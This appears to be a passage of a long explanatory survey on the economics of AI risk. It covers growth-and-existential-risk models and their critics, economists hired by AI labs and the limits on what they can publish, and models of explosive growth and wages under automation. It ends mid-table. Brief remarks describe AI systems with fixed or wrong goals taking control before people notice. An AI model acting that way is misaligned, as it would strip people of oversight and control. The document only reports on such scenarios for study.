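Alex Holness-Tofts and a co-author reviewed the 2020 model in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, with input from Trammell. In that version, making consumer goods raises risk and making safety goods lowers it. If the first effect is far stronger than the second, catastrophe is inevitable. The reviewers doubted that either effect would stay constant. Safety technology might be weak today but powerful later, and a forecast based on today's values would then wrongly predict catastrophe. They concluded that the paper should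 change a reader's mind "a bit, but not much" on such questions. They had more confidence in the simpler idea that richer people are willing to pay more to protect their future.

Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, thought the model left out nearly all of the problem because it assumes a single planner decides for the whole world. He wrote in the discussion of that review that such a planner would build no nuclear weapons and would have prepared for a new coronavirus after the SARS outbreak. Real governments build dangerous technologies partly because they fear a rival will get ahead, and wealth does not remove that fear.

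One reply blamed impatience more than rivalry. It argued that the United States might be willing to pay ten times as much to reduce existential risk if it cared about people in other countries as much as its own, and that the increase would be far larger if it cared equally about future generations. Shulman answered that patience can also make a race worse, since people who care about the distant future have more reason to fight over who controls it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now accept that bad policy could overturn their result, but argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

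*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers some evidence that wealth leads to safety, namely the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp growth of research on alternative energy. Health spending is weak support, however, because people who pay for their own treatment receive most of the benefit, whereas preventing extinction benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing. Alternative energy is a closer parallel, although Shulman thought a well-coordinated world would spend much more on it.

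Trammell has since qualified the argument himself, noting on the podcast *Epoch After Hours* that growth also brings new goods, and that people may want these so much that they become less willing to give up consumption for safety. AI could bring many such goods. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) shows how sensitive the argument is to this point. It gives each unit of AI services the same value no matter how many units people already have, so a growing supply no longer makes safety relatively more valuable.

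Other objections concern AI directly. The benefits in the model take centuries to arrive, because annual risk falls by only 0.4 percent a year and so takes more than 170 years to halve. One defender of Aschenbrenner's draft said that faster growth could shorten this time, but conceded that if AI transforms the world within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits may never arrive. Yudkowsky had argued that slower growth would favour safety because developers can divide the work of building unsafe AI among many people more easily than the work of making AI safe. The model cannot represent this difference. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the model also assumes people remain in charge. If AI systems with fixed values were in control before anyone recognised the danger, a richer society might no longer be able to act on its preference for safety.

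The model is a poor argument for speeding up AI in particular, because its main result concerns all technologies advancing together, including those that protect people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also stress that they are not arguing against regulation, since growth lowers risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### Money, training and career advice

Foundations and charities linked to effective altruism paid for much of this work. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £2.065 million towards GPI's running costs and two later grants totalling £2.395 million, in addition to earlier support in 2022. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism in their 2024 paper. GPI also employed the philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* and criticised an early version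 of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, which is some evidence that such funding did not simply favour alarming conclusions.

GPI ran 20 academic workshops, a summer fellowship for early-career researchers and a predoctoral programme that gave economists research experience before a doctorate. Its website lists 14 placements for alumni of the predoctoral programme, including two at Chicago, two at the London School of Economics and one each at Stanford and MIT. Not all of these economists went on to study AI. In 2025, Trammell helped organise a more specialised course at Stanford, which covered claims that advanced AI would speed up growth, displace workers or cause an existential catastrophe.

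Others wrote lists of questions for economists. *Economics and AI Risk* (Siegmann, 2023) covered competition between AI companies, the sharing of safety information, chip supply and the design of controllable AI. Charlotte Siegmann, then at MIT, hoped that AI forecasts could improve policy as William Nordhaus's economic model of climate change had done. She also warned that AI might change faster than the climate and be harder to measure.

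A more recent guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, begins with the reader's values. Economists who value future people as much as those alive today will probably want to work on the risks of extinction or of regimes that could last indefinitely, while those who put the present generation first might choose unemployment. The guide then recommends comparing risks by how many people they would affect, how badly, how many researchers already work on them and how easy progress would be. It discusses AI systems with the wrong goals, a gradual loss of human influence, extreme concentration of power, and harm that people cause with AI they control.

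Many of the guide's suggested projects extend existing economic theory. In 2015, for example, the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that an employer who doesn't know what actions a worker could take does best with a contract that pays a fixed share of the results. His proof assumes that no action could severely harm the employer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has asked what arrangement would work for an AI agent that could do such harm, and the guide includes this question.

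The guide's most practical advice is to start a project only after asking people in AI policy and safety what they need. It suggests finding mentors at effective altruism conferences or through 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. It also warns that economic forecasts have a mixed record and that some economists will make the risks worse.

Supporters disagree about whether this work belongs in universities. GPI was founded on the belief that it does. The reviewers of Aschenbrenner's paper hoped that an academic literature would persuade officials and the public to take existential risk more seriously, and Siegmann thought that more rigorous academic models could greatly improve estimates of takeoff speed. But the guide notes that economists prefer to study trade-offs, so papers about outcomes as extreme as extinction may be hard to publish. Such questions could therefore be more neglected,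 and more useful to readers outside academia. Chris Leong, who works on AI safety, has argued against building the field at all.

Academic work can also be slow. Aschenbrenner posted his draft in 2019, and he and Trammell were still revising the paper six years later. Such delays matter far more if transformative AI is five years away than if it is 50. Trammell now works both in academia, as a research scholar at Stanford, and outside it, as a senior researcher at Epoch AI.

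## How many economists work on AI risk now, and who employs them?

Economists like Trammell are hard to count. He has two employers, and a list of "AI economists" would group him with people who study how chatbots change office work. In June 2026 The Economist estimated, in what it called a rough tally, that a few dozen economists had taken jobs at the big AI laboratories (*Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, reprinted in the Hindustan Times). The tally leaves out economists at universities, think tanks and organisations that test AI. It also includes laboratory economists who study only ordinary commercial effects, such as who uses AI and what happens to their wages, so the number at the laboratories who work on takeoff or catastrophe is smaller than a few dozen.

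At least 13 economists work on AI risk across all employers. Nine wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and the other four are Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Joel Becker, a METR researcher who began his career in economics. A full count would be higher but probably still small. Becker calls the field shallow in *Economists, mobilize* and thinks economists who joined it could make important contributions quickly. He also points out that many of its most influential researchers have left academic economics or never entered it, so a search of university departments would miss them.

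Company figures need similar care because they can include people who aren't economists or who are employed elsewhere. The Decoder put the staff of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, at around 30 when it opened, but that number includes engineers and social scientists from other fields. OpenAI lists three professors as part-time economists in residence and three doctoral students as visiting researchers. It also supports 14 projects by 19 researchers at other institutions. Counting all 25 people as OpenAI economists would considerably raise a tally of a few dozen.

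Another measure is the share of new NBER working papers about AI. It has risen much more slowly than the share about covid-19, which reached almost a third two months into the pandemic, and even in 2024 more papers dealt with covid than with AI. The Economist suggested two reasons. Covid showed up in economic data almost at once, whereas AI has had few clear effects on national statistics. Economists also tend to expect new technology to raise incomes slowly, so many prefer subjects they consider more important. The NBER share is a poor guide to work on risk, because a paper on AI in call centres counts as much as one on takeoff.

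### Employers outside the AI companies

METR employs Cunningham, Whitfill and Becker. It mainly assesses the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, and those dangers depend partly on how capable the systems will become. In a METR (2026) note, Whitfill and Cunningham gave this link between capability and danger as their reason for working on self-improvement. They study whether the rapid progress of the past five years is likely to speed up and what might slow it down.

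Two other organisations focus on forecasting. Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and built an economic model of automation that anyone can run online. *GATE* (2025), the paper describing the model, explains AI technology to economists and economic concepts to AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and experienced forecasters about AI and other subjects.

The Elasticity Institute is newer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists it as an affiliation for all nine economists who wrote the paper, but seven of them also have university affiliations, and Cunningham and Whitfill work at METR, so the institute looks more like a research network than an employer. METR gave the paper funding and administrative help, and Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, hosted the group. The work has already reached people outside economics,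 including the investment firm Paradigm, which made the *RSI Simulator*, a game and model explorer.

The University of Virginia has an initiative on the economics of transformative AI, with Korinek as faculty director, and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab employs several economists who study AI. Policy institutes mostly study more immediate questions. Nathan Goldschlag, research director at the Economic Innovation Group, discussed work and growth with Korinek and the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar on *The AI Economy and You* (2025), a podcast episode hosted by Kevin Frazier. The Windfall Trust publishes a newsletter on AI economics and policy. Central banks and statistical offices collect data on how firms use AI, and the British government has created an AI economics institute.

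The table below gives examples of the people in these organisations and in the companies.

| Name | Training or academic career | Present post | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Cunningham | PhD, London School of Economics | METR | Lead author of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* |
| Joel Becker | Predoctoral research in economics | METR | Experiments on how AI affects programmers' speed |
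| Philip Trammell | Doctoral study, Oxford | Stanford and Epoch AI | Model of growth and existential risk |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Studied at Columbia, then research fellow at Oxford | Situational Awareness, an investment firm | First draft of the growth and risk model |
| Basil Halperin | PhD, MIT | University of Virginia | Use of interest rates to test AI timelines |
| Charles (Chad) Jones | Professor, Stanford | Anthropic, on leave from Stanford | Theory of semi-endogenous growth |
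| Anton Korinek | PhD, Columbia | Anthropic, on leave from Virginia | Research on growth under transformative AI |
| Alex Imas | Professor, University of Chicago | Google DeepMind, on leave from Chicago | Tracker of evidence on AI and productivity |
| Ronnie Chatterji | Professor, Duke | OpenAI, on leave from Duke | Leadership of OpenAI's economic research |
| Alex Martin Richmond | PhD, MIT | OpenAI | Research on AI and the labour market |
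| Daron Acemoglu | Professor, MIT | MIT | Growth model that implies modest gains from AI |

Several of these economists had already worked in technology or finance. Cunningham worked at Facebook and Twitter and was an assistant professor in Stockholm (METR, *Tom Cunningham*). Halperin was a data scientist at Uber and an analyst at an investment firm (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Basil Halperin*). Korinek spent several years in computing and finance before his doctorate (University of Richmond, *More About Anton Korinek*). A job at an AI company is therefore less of a career change for them than it would be for most professors.

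### Economists of risk and economists of ordinary effects

Cunningham, Trammell, Aschenbrenner, Halperin and Jones have all written about takeoff, timelines or existential risk. Chatterji, Richmond and Acemoglu write mainly about jobs, productivity and growth. Korinek and Imas are harder to classify, because they study how an economy would work if AI could do most human jobs. That question concerns transformative AI, but an economist can answer it without addressing whether people would stay in control.

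Job advertisements show the same range. OpenAI sought economists to measure AI's effects on adoption, productivity, growth and the labour market, subjects that economists could study for almost any new technology. In January 2026, Google DeepMind advertised for a chief economist to work on "post-AGI economics", including the future of scarcity and the distribution of power (Business Today, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. At the other end of the range, an economist in Microsoft's fellowship programme studies how spreadsheets affected auditors' wages, hoping to learn something about AI from an earlier technology.

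Becker thinks economists should choose their subjects differently. He ranks timelines and takeoff first, then how governments should respond to them. In his view, studies of how earlier AI systems affected workers matter little, and questions about jobs and adoption are central only where they affect what the big AI companies will be able to produce. One such question is how quickly those companies can replace their own researchers with machines.

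This seems too narrow. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, higher economic output pays for more chips and data, which in turn improve AI, so evidence on how quickly ordinary businesses adopt AI is also relevant to takeoff. Someone who regards mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth as a risk in itself would also draw the boundary differently. But Becker is right that the number of economists in AI can grow without much more research on takeoff, since most of the subjects in OpenAI's advertisement have no direct connection to it.

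### The companies hire

OpenAI had economic researchers before the 2026 hires attracted attention. Some were on its AGI Readiness team, which worked on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024). The economic research group moved as well.

OpenAI also hired Chatterji, from Duke University, as chief economist. An interviewer for iCapital, an investment company, credited him with building his team from scratch, but that overlooks the earlier group. Chatterji said he began by talking to people who had been chief economists at other companies. The team has since hired specialists such as Richmond, who had led research on labour market trends at the Burning Glass Institute, according to a speaker biography for OpenAI's *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (2026).

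Anthropic began with outside advisers, appointing Korinek and nine others to an Economic Advisory Council in June 2025. Korinek said at the time that he would advise on research and comment on the company's assessments of AI's economic impact (Hendrick 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). Less than a year later, he went to work for Anthropic.

Anthropic announced that appointment when it opened the Anthropic Institute, which combined its economic research with a team that tests the most dangerous abilities of AI systems and another that studies how people use AI. Korinek took leave from the University of Virginia to lead research on how transformative AI could change economic activity. Anthropic also hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, to connect its economic research with the training of its models. Hitzig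 had resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported that she feared OpenAI's promises about how it would handle advertising would not last.

Jones, whose growth equation outsiders use to estimate how fast Anthropic's technology might improve, joined the company later in the year. Google DeepMind hired Imas, of the University of Chicago, as director of AGI economics. Tiku (2026) noted in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, a Washington Post article, that Jones, Korinek and Imas were all on leave from their universities and had published research on the possible economic benefits of highly advanced AI.

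### Can company economists publish freely?

Money is an obvious attraction. Celia Ford reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics run from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. The Economist found that fairly junior posts at AI laboratories can pay $300,000 a year or more. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, cited pay data that put total compensation for senior researchers as high as $925,000.

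Some economists also receive shares or share options, which create a more direct conflict of interest than salary does, because a study that makes AI look useful and safe could raise the value of its author's investments. AI companies gain credibility from their economists' academic reputations. Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, said that AI companies know the public is becoming more sceptical, and that he hoped they did not want economists merely to promote their views or add to the hype.

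A move to industry may change what researchers publish. Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago and his colleagues studied AI researchers, more than two-thirds of whom worked in industry by 2019, up from less than half in 2001. According to The Economist's account of the study, those who left academia for good went on to publish fewer papers and file more patents, which Akcigit and his colleagues described as a shift from open science to proprietary innovation.

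The comparison with economists is imperfect because they have little to patent, and a company that hires one to inform the public needs published research. Jones, Korinek and Imas also have university posts to return to, whereas the finding concerns permanent moves. But even without patents, a company can keep an economist's work private by using it for internal planning or declining to release it.

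The best-known complaint of this kind came from Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI in September 2025 and later joined METR. At OpenAI he had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on reporting by WIRED, he had grown frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo, summarising the same WIRED report, wrote that OpenAI had become more guarded about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had reportedly left over the issue.

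OpenAI denied the accusation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded in an internal message that the company should help solve the problems AI creates as well as draw attention to them. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it does not answer the complaint. An economist could finish a sound study of job losses long before anyone knew how to prevent them, and the public would have an interest in seeing it immediately.

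Both accounts of the dispute depend on a single report that relied partly on unnamed sources, so they are weak evidence of how often OpenAI holds back research. However, Cunningham and Whitfill said in their July 2026 note that over the previous six months AI companies had released a lot of useful data on how AI affects their own research, and one of their examples came from OpenAI. They also said the companies could release much more.

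Brad Carson, a former university president, made the broader allegation to Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Carson chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies, so he is unlikely to invent complaints against the industry. He compared this to working for Exxon, which he said would not let its staff write whatever they wanted about climate change.

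Other economists and executives describe more freedom. Levine (2026), three weeks into a job at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had a lot of flexibility to study what interested him, which was the effect of transformative AI on poorer countries. Three weeks is too short, however, to test whether he is also free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic has promised that its institute will report candidly on what it learns. Jack Clark, who heads the institute, has said that the company's research produces better data for the world even when the findings reflect badly on AI.

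Outsiders can't verify such promises by counting the unfavourable studies a company publishes. Three would show that it allows some criticism, but readers still wouldn't know whether its economists wrote three or 30. Public resignations like Hitzig's give some information about what happens inside, but they require giving up a job, and an economist whose main complaint is a few delayed papers may decide to stay.

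Even if a company publishes all its data, they may give only part of the answer. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that records of how people use ChatGPT can't show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Financial Times report, companies have data that independent researchers lack, but the data cover only part of the market, and the companies have an interest in the spread of the technology they are studying.

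The prospect of a job can also influence people who have not taken one. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, said that most people who worked on his floor when he was at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day. He worried that this narrows the research they choose and the policies they recommend, and he publicly ruled out ever working for a big technology company. If he is right, a count of economists employed by the companies understates the companies' influence on the field.

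### The case for going inside

The strongest reason for an economist to join an AI company is that it has the data needed to study takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues listed what they most wanted AI companies to publish, including how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how the companies divide their research budgets between people, data and computing power, and how many technical advances come from AI. An economist at Anthropic or OpenAI might get some of these numbers by asking a colleague. Outsiders rely on what the companies release, and Whitfill and Cunningham describe their estimates as very loose.

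An economist who works at an AI company might also influence what it does. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reported that Peter McCrory wants to find out whether Anthropic can direct its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, though he said he did not know whether it was possible. Economists have long had a theory of how incentives steer innovation, but few have had the chance to try it from within a leading developer. McCrory also described the project as part of an effort to weigh the public costs of Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests, an effort that will be tested most when the two conflict.

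Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who joined OpenAI in 2026, has argued that decisions made privately inside the companies will matter more to the future of AI than most people realise. Ford, who reported his argument, accepted that access strongly attracts people and that academics also face bad incentives. She found employees of the leading companies surprisingly open, even about their employers' faults. But she thought that some subjects would remain off limits, and that experts who spend their days with a company's leaders could gradually come to share their views. She added that every expert a company hires is one fewer for independent research. The field is small enough that a few departures can make a noticeable difference.

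Economists who work outside AI companies are not completely independent either. METR runs on donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but its work depends on AI companies giving it access to their models and free use of them. If a company withdrew that access, METR's economists could still build takeoff models, but they would have fewer measurements to put into them. Publishing the items on Cunningham and colleagues' list would reduce this dependence, because any economist could then check the estimates without joining a company or getting its permission.

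## Could automating work make economic growth keep accelerating?

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Engines, electricity and computers took over much human work in that time without changing the rate for long. Some economists think that machines able to do all the remaining work could make growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate would keep rising. Others expect that a few hard-to-automate tasks would limit growth across the whole economy.

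### Machines that build machines

In a normal economy, investment alone can't sustain growth. A company that buys every employee a second computer gains less than it did from the first, because it still has the same employees. As capital accumulates, each addition yields less, and growth fades unless technology improves.

If machines can do everything a worker does, a new machine needs nobody to operate it. Output then rises in proportion to capital, so Y = A · K, where A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe A as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a share δ of the machines wears out, then

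growth = s · A − δ

Suppose that each year a machine produces half its own value, people invest 30 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out. The economy then grows by 10 percent a year. If people invest 40 percent instead, it grows by 15 percent. Both rates are extraordinary, but they stay constant. For growth to accelerate, the machines must also get better. If output per machine rises by 2 percent a year and investment stays at 30 percent, growth starts at 12 percent, including 2 points that come directly from better machines, and reaches 27 percent after 35 years.

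Trammell and Korinek show that even if people save less as they become richer, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, under standard assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption. Land and other natural resources are a more serious limit, because machines can't reproduce them. Resources currently earn less than 5 percent of income. If their share stayed at 5 percent, full automation would raise long-run growth from 2 percent to about 27 percent, but the growth rate would then level off. If resources proved hard to replace, their share would rise and they would eventually limit output. That point may be distant, since people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight.

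If wages keep rising, even an expensive machine that can do all human work will eventually cost less than a person, so automation on this scale doesn't require cheap robots either. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth is likely at some point, but they don't say when.

### When some tasks still need people

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divided the economy into tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. They began with a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Long-run growth in that model equals g/(1−α), where g is the rate at which technology improves and α is the share of tasks that machines do. Raising α from one-third to two-thirds doubles growth. Under this model, two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and capital's share of income, but both were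 fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

Aghion and colleagues therefore set the elasticity below one, so that an abundance of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. This produces Baumol's cost disease. When farming becomes very productive, for example, food gets so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and slow-improving services take up more of the economy. Growth then depends mostly on tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

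An elasticity of one half makes the arithmetic simple. Let each task start with an output of 1, and let total output be 1 divided by the average of 1/x, where x is the output of each task. If AI makes half the tasks infinitely productive, their 1/x falls to zero, the average falls to one half, and total output doubles. In general, making a share s of tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by 1/(1−s). This assumes that the other tasks keep the same workers. If the workers whom AI replaces move into the remaining tasks, the multiple is 1/(1−s)² instead:

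| Share of tasks made infinitely productive | Output if workers stay in their tasks | Output if replaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

The first row resembles an example from a talk by Stanford's Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises. In that example, infinitely productive software would add only about 2 percent to GDP. Computers are everywhere, but they are so cheap that business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 percent of GDP, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*.

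Output can grow very fast even if there is a limit on it. A tenfold rise over 35 years is almost 7 percent a year, more than three times the usual American rate. But the growth would stop once the economy came close to the limit. The limit disappears only in the last row, where people are no longer the scarce input and the economy follows the simple equation for machines that build machines.

Automation can also continue forever without accelerating growth. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year. With an elasticity of one half, automating 1 percent of those tasks a year is enough to sustain 2 percent growth. Machines end up doing nearly all tasks, yet in the simulation labour still earns about two-thirds of income because the few tasks left to humans are essential and expensive. The national statistics of an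 economy approaching full automation could therefore look much like those of the twentieth century.

### Automating the search for ideas

Machines can also do research, which would raise the rate at which technology improves. Aghion and colleagues put machines into the equation for semi-endogenous growth, in which β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. They kept the elasticity between research tasks below one. The outcome depends on how far automation goes:

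| Research tasks that machines do | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| The share rises once and then stops | Unchanged, though technology reaches a higher level |
| Machines take over a fixed fraction of the remainder each year | Steady, at a higher rate |
| All of them, with β below 1 | Diverges |
| All of them, with β above 1 | Fades unless the population grows |

The one-time rise helps because it lets the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks, but after that, progress again depends on how many researchers there are. Continuous automation keeps reducing the number of tasks they have to do, which has the same effect as a growing research workforce. With an elasticity of one half, automating 1 percent of the remaining research tasks each year is equivalent to adding 2 percent more researchers each year. For the whole US economy, Trammell and Korinek use a β of about 3 from Bloom and colleagues,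 who also give a lower figure of 2.5 that assumes faster wage growth. With a β of 3, automation at this pace would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

Full automation creates a feedback loop in which 1 percent better technology raises output by 1 percent, which pays for 1 percent more research machines. But better technology also makes the next idea β percent harder to find. If β is below one, each round is still faster than the last, and output becomes infinite in finite time. In a simplified version where capital grows in step with technology, the time until this happens is 1/((1−β) × the current growth rate). With β at 0.5 and growth at 10 percent a year, that is 20 years. Aghion and colleagues distinguish this from a milder explosion in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so some limit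 missing from the equations would have to slow growth first.

A β of 3 is far too high for automated research alone to cause an explosion. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion, but they expect a temporary surge. They calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. A surge on this scale might also produce the robots needed to automate everything else.

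Automating production makes the loop stronger, because each improvement in technology then leads to more additional capital. When the elasticity between tasks is exactly one, output diverges if

ξ/(1−α) > β

where ξ (xi) is the share of research tasks that machines do and α is their share of production tasks. If machines do all the research and β is 3, they need to do more than two-thirds of production. They don't need to do everything, which is why the elasticity matters so much. Below one, the remaining human tasks limit output again. If machines do all the production as well, output diverges whatever the value of β.

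Even complete automation might not make growth keep accelerating. AI could search for ideas faster than people, but Aghion and colleagues point out that this does not create more ideas to find. Some essential processes are also subject to physical limits. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics leave power plants little room to improve. In an economy that needs both, the power plants limit growth.

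Incentives could slow research too. An inventor profits only until a rival produces something better, so very rapid innovation can make each invention less profitable. Aghion and colleagues built a model in which this makes growth taper off. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI at first encourages firms to attempt more radical inventions, but past a certain level of automation they can switch to smaller, safer ones. These results apply to research that firms do for profit, and governments can pay for worthwhile research that is unprofitable.

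### How quickly will the last tasks go?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much these limiting tasks, which they call weak links, have mattered so far. They found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. A firm gains almost nothing when it first replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same, but it gains afterwards as the machine improves. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, the United States would have lost 87 percent of its total factor productivity growth from then to 2023.

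Jones and Tonetti then used these estimates to simulate the future, with machines doing more of both production and research. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, with growth exploding only when machines take over the last weak links.

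Jones and Tonetti's estimates are rough. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic, and they describe the numbers as preliminary. They cite better evidence that the elasticity is below one, including an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour. But that estimate comes from an economy in which machines couldn't do most human jobs. In their model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, even though the tasks are not substitutes for one another. A low elasticity in past data is therefore weak evidence of how many tasks AI will be able to take over.

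Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the argument in less technical terms. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because someone must still decide what to calculate. Jones considers it distinctly possible that AI will accelerate growth, with weak links delaying the largest gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites the essay to support its expectation of modest effects in the medium term, which is a fair reading if it isn't extended to the long run. Jones also warns that weak links may bring risks forward. An AI that is superhuman only at writing software couldn't run the economy, but a criminal could use it to break into a bank or a virology laboratory.

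### Why Acemoglu expects so little

Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take over by the average saving on each. In round numbers, 5 percent of tasks times a 15 percent saving gives 0.75 percent over ten years. Bazzichi and colleagues say his figure is low because businesses could profitably automate only a limited share of tasks and most measured savings come from tasks that are easy for AI.

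Acemoglu's estimate is sensitive to both the share of tasks AI takes over and the savings on each. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. In the rounded calculation above, reaching 0.7 points would require AI to do 20 percent of tasks and save 35 percent on each. Both figures seem possible if AI keeps improving over the decade.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, objected that the estimate leaves out new products. A method that counts only savings on existing work misses the value of a drug nobody could make before. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that AI has helped companies grow mainly by speeding up the development of new products, which supports Cowen's objection. They also note that Acemoglu, like many others, models production and leaves out research. Acemoglu's estimate is best read as the gain from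 using AI to do some existing work more cheaply. It doesn't rule out explosive growth, because his method can't produce that result.

Researchers at Epoch AI assume the opposite, that AI will eventually automate the production of both goods and ideas. Growing capital then adds to both the effective workforce and research, so growth accelerates for the reasons already given. Trammell and Korinek report that Epoch's GATE model and a similar model by another group suggest AI could automate nearly all research within several years, followed by rapid economic growth, though they note that both models have speculative elements. The case for accelerating growth depends much more on the assumption of near-complete automation than on the economics that follows from it.

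### What would happen to wages?

A falling labour share doesn't have to mean falling wages. If labour's share of income fell from 60 to 6 percent while output rose 20-fold, total wages would double. Trammell and Korinek find that the share almost always falls towards zero once machines can replace workers in general, but that wages could go either way:

| How machines compare with workers | Growth | Wages |
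|---|---|---|
| Close but imperfect substitutes | Accelerates | Rise rapidly |
| Perfect substitutes | Accelerates | Stagnate |
| Close but imperfect substitutes, with scarce land | Higher but steady | Rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes, with scarce land | Higher but steady | Fall towards zero |

The table assumes that inventors concentrate on improving machines. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have different skills from the existing population, both groups gain from trade, and total wages rise even if some workers lose. If they have identical skills, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. Scarce land makes the outcome for wages worse, because people must share it with a growing number of machines. Wages can also fall if investors stop buying equipment for workers and build robots instead.

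In 2024 Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh modelled the transition. As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on those that remain, and each worker becomes more valuable. Wages rise as long as there is enough capital to do the automated tasks. If automation outpaces the supply of capital, people and machines compete for the same tasks, which can happen before machines are able to do everything. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios for full automation, which are based on macroeconomic data, wages rise and then fall to a low level. Wages don't have to fall if automation stays slow enough for capital to keep up.

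Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise in wages robust, but not the low final wage. They show that two versions of the production function can fit today's data equally well but imply different wages after full automation. Rising wages during the transition would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe from low wages later.

The economist Pascual Restrepo studied work and growth in an economy where machines can do most tasks. In his analysis, machines eventually take over all the work that growth depends on, though people may keep some of the other work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Whether workers end up better off than today depends on how much computing power it takes to replace them.

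New kinds of jobs have offset automation in the past, but a machine with every human ability could do the new jobs too. The main exception is work that customers want a person to do. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as examples. Trammell and Korinek draw a comparison with horses, which people still spend a lot of money on even though motor vehicles replaced them in most jobs. Demand for human workers could preserve some wages, though economic theory can't predict how much people would pay.

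### Why the forecasts differ

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers mainly to weak links. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, gives a longer list that also includes how many tasks AI can do, how fast businesses adopt it, and whether it speeds up innovation. The main results make different choices on these points:

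| Source | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
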